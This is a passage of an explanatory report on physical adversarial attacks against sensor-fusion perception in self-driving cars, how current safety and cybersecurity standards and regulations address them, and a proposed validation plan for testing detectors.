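A majority vote also works only for yes-or-no questions. For others, such as where the lane is, Mobileye proposes a primary system, a fallback and a guardian that checks the primary's answer. If the guardian rejects that answer, the car uses the fallback's. Mobileye states that if each of the three fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, and the failures are independent, the error of the combination is of order $\epsilon^2$. This is because any one failure leaves the other two able to produce a valid answer. A cause that misleads both the primary and the guardian removes this protection.

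Mobileye does not simply brake whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, because with three sensors this rule would triple the probability of unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*.

Mobileye no longer presents failure rates as sufficient evidence of safety. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) wrote in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that a long average time between failures is critical but doesn't by itself demonstrate safety. They added a requirement to eliminate unreasonable risk and to be open about where that boundary lies.

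### Conditions that an attacker chooses

A limit on $c$ is plausible for weather. Fog may degrade cameras and LiDAR together, but engineers can record how often fog occurs on a given route and how often both subsystems fail in it. They would estimate $q$ in the table above from those records.

Attacks have no natural frequency, because an attacker decides when to carry one out and can choose the road, light and approach on which it works best. A million hours without an attack don't show that the next month will also be free of attacks, especially if someone publishes a method in the meantime. Failures in different cars are not independent either, since one object can affect every passing car that runs the same software.

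Engineering tests can measure how often a car crashes when it encounters an adversarial object, but not how often it will encounter one. If the car crashes in half of these encounters, it can have at most one encounter per 500 million hours to stay within one accident per billion hours. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 300 million hours annually, so one encounter across the fleet every 20 months would reach that limit.

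The 2017 paper lists hardware failures, software failures and sensing mistakes as the causes of accidents that its driving rules can't prevent. Its argument may hold for ordinary sensing mistakes without covering those an attacker causes. Using separate sensor types still makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to find an object that misleads all of them, but the product of their ordinary miss rates doesn't measure that difficulty.

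### What small tests can establish

If a failure has probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 percent confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Independent runs without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
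| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A hundred clean runs therefore don't rule out a failure in one of every 34 encounters. The top row applies to the 28 unsuccessful tests on commercial cars. Three runs without an effect are compatible with an attack that works 63 percent of the time, and three successes are compatible with one that works only 37 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not calculate statistical significance for single combinations and could not carry out 30 or more runs of each. Their overall rate is more informative because it is based on 90 runs, although many of these share a car or an attack.

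The simulated stop-sign tests used ten runs per speed. More runs would have had limited benefit, because every run used the same measured detection rates and repeating the simulation can't correct an error in them.

Successive frames are even less independent. A standard approximation for $n$ frames from approaches of $k$ frames each, with a correlation $\rho$ between frames of the same approach, is

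$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If 300 frames come from three approaches and frames from the same approach have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 6 independent frames. If the detector makes no errors in them, the upper bound on its error rate is about 39 percent, compared with 1 percent for 300 independent frames. The road test with camera, LiDAR and radar has the same problem.

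These bounds apply only to the conditions in which the runs took place, so a bound from a hundred runs past an ordinary cone does not apply to runs past a deformed one.

### The state of the evidence in 2026

The April 2026 review by Khan and colleagues covers 48 papers published between 2019 and 2025, selected from 124 candidates. Of these, 41 manipulate the sensor inputs, 7 target the processing and 6 target the fusion, with some papers in more than one group. Most test their attacks only on recorded data or in simulation. Black-box attacks are largely limited to cameras, while work on LiDAR and radar mostly assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the system.

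The review's main table lists seven attacks on systems that fuse sensors, but three change the data from only one sensor. Of the other four, one changes LiDAR and satellite positioning data, two change camera and LiDAR data, and one changes camera, LiDAR and radar data. Sixteen of the 48 papers propose defences for multi-sensor systems. Khan and colleagues criticize such proposals for often lacking evidence that the fusion would stop the attack in question.

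None of the three attacks that include a camera was demonstrated on a commercial driverless vehicle. Only Zhu and colleagues tested theirs on a road against all the targeted sensors, and they used a research car running perception software they had chosen. Wang and colleagues tested commercial cars, but these were ordinary models with sign recognition, and the attacks on them involved only the camera.

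Evidence about road incidents is harder to interpret. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road safety agency NHTSA between July 2021 and May 2024, but they don't break the number down by cause or link any crash to an attack. Investigators could also mistake a successful attack for an ordinary perception failure if someone removed the object used in it before the investigation began.

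## What safety standards ask of learned perception

As of late 2026, several documents address the safety of learned detectors, but most are voluntary. A company may ignore standards from ISO, the international standards body, unless a law or a contract requires them. By contrast, a manufacturer must meet a UN vehicle regulation to sell a car in the countries that apply it. The deformed cone that Cao and colleagues designed illustrates where these documents overlap and where they leave gaps. In that attack, no part of the car is broken, but the networks perform badly because someone deliberately caused them to.

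### Three standards and one cone

ISO 26262 (2018), the main standard for functional safety in cars, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which they rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how well a driver could control the outcome. If the design relies on two components being independent, Part 9 requires an analysis of dependent failures. A typical finding is a shared power supply whose failure would disable both the camera and the LiDAR.

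There is no fault when both networks miss a cone, although the miss resembles another dependent failure. The sensors measure the cone's surface correctly, and the networks compute exactly what their parameters specify. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, points out that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe as long as everything works. ISO 21448 covers systems that perceive their surroundings wrongly without having a fault. Its examples of causes include a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input and the heuristics a system uses for fusion.

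ISO 21448 calls for engineers to test known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A triggering condition is a specific condition that sets off a hazard. A traffic cone crushed by a lorry could be one, and ISO 21448 clearly applies if the car fails to detect it.

If someone makes the same dents on purpose, the answer is less clear. ISO's scope for the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, and an overview in the introduction assigns attacks on security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. But the same overview assigns weaknesses of AI algorithms and the effects of a vehicle's surroundings to ISO 21448, and the cone involves both. The detector makes the same mistake whether a lorry or an attacker dented the cone, because the camera and LiDAR data are the same.

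ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), or ISO/SAE 21434, describes processes for managing cybersecurity risk without prescribing specific technologies. Its threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) rates a threat by its impact and by how feasible the attack is. A security team could treat the networks' sensitivity to shape as a vulnerability, or it could object that nobody has broken into the car's electronics and that a detector that misses cones is a matter for the perception engineers. If the safety team has also excluded the cone because it counts as an attack, neither team tests it.

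The ratings can also hide the hazard. A safety team may rate exposure as very low because nobody has recorded such an attack on the road, and a security team may rate feasibility as low because the attacker must know the networks. Both ratings are defensible, but neither team has found out how the detector behaves under such an attack.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, propose running the two analyses together from one shared description of the system. They applied the method to camera perception and rated an object crafted by an attacker and placed in the scene as a high risk of medium feasibility. They acknowledge that the ratings rest on their own judgement, not on incident data. Against high risks they suggest, among other measures, adversarial training, detecting attacks while the car is running, and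 sensor fusion, although fusion does little against an object that misleads every source.

A sensible division of work would make the perception team responsible for the missed cone, whether or not the cone was adversarial, because that team can retrain the networks. The security team would decide which capabilities to assume an attacker has and supply the test objects. Neither standard specifies this division, which follows from the gap between them.

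### What UN Regulation 155 requires

In *The Interaction between “Artificial Intelligence” and “the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems”*, Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025) note that UN Regulation 155 has made cybersecurity part of type approval in markets such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. In type approval, an authority checks a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it.

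UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), in the version in force since January 2025, requires an exhaustive risk assessment for each vehicle type, proportionate protection against the risks, and sufficient testing before approval. The approval authority also has a vehicle tested, concentrating on the high risks, and must refuse approval if the manufacturer has skipped the risk assessment or the tests. The regulation doesn't require conformity with ISO/SAE 21434, which it mentions only in a footnote as an example of what assessors should know. However, the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, states in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements of the regulation and the standard map closely onto each other.

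An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. Two of them, interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, are similar to the attacks on perception. Its example of manipulation is a magnet that disturbs a sensor on the gearbox. The magnet is a fair precedent for the cone, since both exploit what a sensor measures and leave the software unchanged. But the list doesn't include inputs designed to mislead a learned model.

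The protections listed in the annex are poorly suited to the cone attack. The annex calls for measures to prevent and detect unauthorized access as a defense against manipulated sensors, but an attacker can put a cone on a public road without any access to the car. Elsewhere it suggests correlating data from different sources, which doesn't help when both networks miss the same cone.

The manufacturer still can't ignore the cone just because the annex doesn't list it, since the risk assessment has to cover "any other relevant risk". If a listed protection isn't sufficient, the manufacturer must find another. Whether the cone counts as a relevant risk depends largely on how an authority interprets the regulation's definition of cybersecurity, which is the protection of electrical or electronic components from cyber threats. On a narrow reading, a piece of plastic on the road isn't a cyber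 threat, but a broader reading fits the magnet example better. A British proposal of April 2026 to amend the threat list wouldn't settle the matter. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), it covers false messages, injected code, malware and similar attacks, but not objects on the road.

A manufacturer that decides to test the cone gets little help with how to do it. According to HORIBA MIRA's *Global Platform Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), the testing requirements in ISO/SAE 21434 are "very high-level", and the technical report meant to expand on them will contain only guidance. In August 2025, Wooderson and colleagues, who include engineers from the same British consultancy, described ISO/IEC 27090, a general standard on security threats to AI systems, as in the early stages of development.

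### Documents written for learned models

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in vehicles. It is a voluntary specification, and ISO already lists it as due for revision. It gives no detailed requirements for what makes a model safe enough, because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Each project has to argue, with evidence, that its own model is safe enough. The specification has clauses on testing AI components, on virtual and physical tests, on data from cars in service, and on retraining and renewed approval.

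*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) lists adversarial testing and robustness testing among the methods in ISO/PAS 8800, but discusses them as ways to keep the behaviour of language models in cars in line with human values. Pavlitska and colleagues write that the specification directly addresses the lack of robustness and recommends redundancy, robustness tests and more varied training data.

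ISO/PAS 8800, however, leaves hazard analysis to the other standards. If neither the safety team nor the security team has covered the cone, nothing in this specification requires them to consider it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how engineers derive a model's safety requirements under the specification, partly from a definition of the inputs the model must handle. If that definition covers only undamaged cones, a detector can meet every requirement and still miss a dented one.

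*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that they haven't done this for Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but can ask a human to take over. The conversion is hard for cases like the cone because nobody knows how many deformed cones a car will meet.

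UL 4600, an American standard that is also voluntary, calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerabilities as a challenge of neural networks and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. It is therefore the vehicle standard that most clearly calls for manufacturers to address the cone.

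### Rules for cars that drive themselves

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case and a safety management system. The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to different UN agreements. One is a type-approval regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. Under the 1958 agreement, countries have six months to object before a new regulation takes effect, so this one wasn't yet binding in October 2026.

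The other text is a global technical regulation, which binds no one in a country until that country adopts it into law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the regulation's main duties: a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use. The summary doesn't mention adversarial inputs, but an authority could still ask how a safety case deals with an object that misleads every sensor, because the safety case has to cover the whole driving task. The motoring federation FIA cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the rules are a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

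Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 has set the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. As first adopted, it applied to vehicles built in small series and required tests, audits of safety management, and reports on cars in service.

The most explicit duty is in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024), which requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and secure, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. However, Article 2(2) exempts products under the EU's type-approval law, including cars, from most of the duties for high-risk systems. The Commission must instead take those requirements into account when it writes later vehicle rules on AI safety components. Until it does, Article 15 doesn't oblige a carmaker to test a detector against adversarial examples. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore overstate the Act's direct reach when they count autonomous driving among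 the applications Article 15 covers.

The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The road safety agency, NHTSA, can order a recall if it finds a defect, and it requires reports of certain crashes that involve automated systems. As of 2025, no federal standard set a general test for the perception of an automated driving system, so companies largely decided for themselves whether to test a car against an adversarial object, such as a modified traffic cone, before selling it.

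| Document | Binding? | Does it cover adversarial inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | no | no, it covers faults |
| ISO 21448 | no | covers weak robustness but excludes cybersecurity threats |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | no | covers attacks in general |
| UN Regulation 155 | yes, where countries apply it | lists sensor interference and manipulation, but no inputs built to mislead a model |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | no | lists adversarial testing as a method |
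| UL 4600 | no | names adversarial vulnerabilities |
| UN Regulation 185 | not yet in force | only through the general safety case, as far as the summaries show |
| EU AI Act | yes, but mostly not for type-approved vehicles | names adversarial examples |

### A validation plan for one detector

Suppose a manufacturer wants to test a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data in a car that drives at up to 25 miles per hour. The plan below separates what the documents ask for from what the attack research suggests. (An ISO requirement applies only to a company that claims to follow the standard.)

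| Step | What a standard or rule requires | What the research suggests adding |
|---|---|---|
| state the hazard | hazard analysis (ISO 26262, ISO 21448) | include objects that every source misses |
| set the attacker's abilities | rating of threats (ISO/SAE 21434), all relevant risks (Regulation 155) | assume full knowledge of the networks |
| build test samples | no specific method | derive the data for all sources from one object |
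| test the detector | tests of the AI component (ISO/PAS 8800) | count late detections per approach, not per frame |
| test the whole car | tests of the integrated system (ISO 21448) | use the same objects in a closed loop |
| test each update | renewed validation after retraining (ISO/PAS 8800) | optimize new objects against the new model |
| monitor cars in service | monitoring and yearly reports (Regulation 155) | keep raw data from late detections |

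The hazard must be stated specifically enough to test, such as "the car doesn't detect a cone in its lane early enough to stop" rather than "the detector may be fooled". At 25 miles per hour, the car needs 7 metres to brake. If its tracker needs three consecutive detections at ten frames per second and the planner needs another 0.1 seconds, the car travels a further 3.4 metres between the first detection and the start of braking. The first detection therefore has to come at least 10.4 metres before the cone.

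The plan could assume an attacker who knows both networks, has recorded the road and can move any part of the cone's surface by up to 2 centimetres along each axis, but can't touch the car. These were roughly the conditions in the 2021 study. The assumption of full knowledge matters because the attack on the cone succeeded in only 9 percent of scenes without gradients. A manufacturer that tested only black-box attacks could therefore conclude that its detector was robust when the search for attacks was weak. Further rounds could allow changes of colour, or false signals to the sensors.

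To make the test samples, the test team changes the shape of one simulated object and computes both the camera and LiDAR data from it, so that the two sources always show the same scene. If the detector uses earlier LiDAR sweeps, the object has to appear in those as well. Each test also needs an ordinary cone and a randomly dented one as controls. Changing only the camera data or only the LiDAR data can still show which branch of the detector is weak, but no real object would produce such a pair of inputs.

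In a hypothetical detector test, a car makes 300 simulated approaches on different roads to each of three traffic cones. It never detects the ordinary cone too late, but it detects the randomly dented cone too late in 3 approaches and the optimized cone too late in 60. The 3 late detections are an ordinary safety problem, and the additional 57 are a measure of what an attacker could add. A plausible pass criterion is that the optimized cone may cause only slightly more late detections than the randomly dented one. No standard sets the exact margin, so the manufacturer has to choose and defend it. Even if the test produced no late detections, the result would apply only to cones from the particular search that produced the optimized cone.

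In the closed-loop test, the complete car, with its tracker and planner, then has to stop for the same cones in simulation. The team should run this with the separate emergency brake to measure the risk to people, and without it to see whether the perception fault remains. The test should also include drives on empty roads, because a car whose detector no longer misses cones may now brake for shadows. Tests with a few printed cones on a closed track can then show how far to trust the simulation.

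When a manufacturer updates a perception model, rerunning old test objects takes little effort but can make the new model look more robust than it is. In the 2021 study, toy cars optimized to fool one pair of networks fooled other pairs about 75 percent of the time. If 100 stored objects all fooled the old model, a new model that is no more robust might therefore detect about 25 of them. The manufacturer has to repeat the search for adversarial objects against the new model to find out whether it is more robust. Regulation 155 also requires the manufacturer to notify the approval authority of any change that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance.

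UNECE requires manufacturers to monitor continually for attacks, to be able to detect them from vehicle data and logs, and to report at least once a year. A missed cone is hard to detect this way because it leaves no entry in the list of objects. The car can record indirect signs, such as a first detection at 6 metres in clear weather, sudden braking, or LiDAR points in the lane that match no reported object. It should then keep the raw camera and LiDAR data from the preceding seconds. If several cars report a late detection at the same spot, someone can inspect the object before it disappears.

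### How much adversarial testing is worthwhile

This plan takes time that engineers could spend on handling rain, darkness and children running into the road. The attacks also appear to be rare. Khan and colleagues linked none of the 617 crashes they cited to an attack. An attack could go unnoticed, but a manufacturer can't justify an unlimited budget on that possibility alone.

Someone who wants to cause a single crash also has simpler options, such as removing a stop sign, which takes no knowledge of neural networks and can endanger human drivers as well. An advantage of the deformed cone is that its design is a computer file, which others can copy and try on every car with the same software. But the 2021 cone worked best on the road and against the networks it was made for.

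The third objection is that the tests never end. Fifty kinds of object, 20 roads, 5 speeds and 4 light conditions already make 20,000 combinations to test for every version of the model. At four hours per object, about what Cao and colleagues needed, optimizing one object of each kind for each road takes 4,000 hours of computing, or less than two days on 100 machines. The larger problem is that a detector can pass all of these tests and fail on the next object. Wooderson and colleagues describe the contest as uneven, because a manufacturer has limited time before production while attackers have the vehicle's whole life and need to succeed only once.

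The main reply is that an adversarial object can reveal a weakness shared by several sources, and that weakness could also cause a crash without an attacker. Pavlitska and colleagues argue that the same sensitivity to small changes leads to both accidental failures and successful attacks. They give no measurements, but some of the attack studies do, mostly in their control tests.

In the 2021 study, both networks missed even the randomly dented cone in 8 percent of scenes. If 1 cone in 1,000 on the road were that badly dented, both sources would miss 80 cones per million for this reason alone, compared with 1 per million for independent sources that each miss 1 in 1,000. Similarly, the plain grey sphere on car roofs hid nearly a quarter of the cars from the cascaded detector, and real cars often carry objects on their roofs. The stripes of an ordinary fence can in principle confuse a stereo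 camera as an attacker's pattern does.

However, Apollo 5.5 detected both of the ordinary damaged cones that Cao and colleagues used in their survey, and the gap between 8 and 100 percent suggests that chance rarely produces the worst shapes. The randomly dented cone was also generated by software, and real damage may look quite different. The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the reply, in which some weaknesses that attackers exploit also cause failures without an attacker, but far less often.

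That justifies using adversarial search to find shared causes of failure, but not trying to cover every possible attack. A few dozen physically consistent objects would show whether the camera and LiDAR networks tend to fail together and on what kinds of shape. Engineers could then collect real examples of those shapes, such as crushed cones and loaded roofs, and test them like any other hazard under ISO 21448. To decide how far to go beyond that, they could use the proposed cybersecurity assurance levels that HORIBA MIRA describes, which give engineers a way to justify the breadth and depth of their work on a particular risk.

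Researchers could test the reply directly by retraining a detector on optimized objects and then measuring how often both sources miss naturally damaged objects. If those misses became rarer, the adversarial tests would have improved safety even on roads where no attack takes place.
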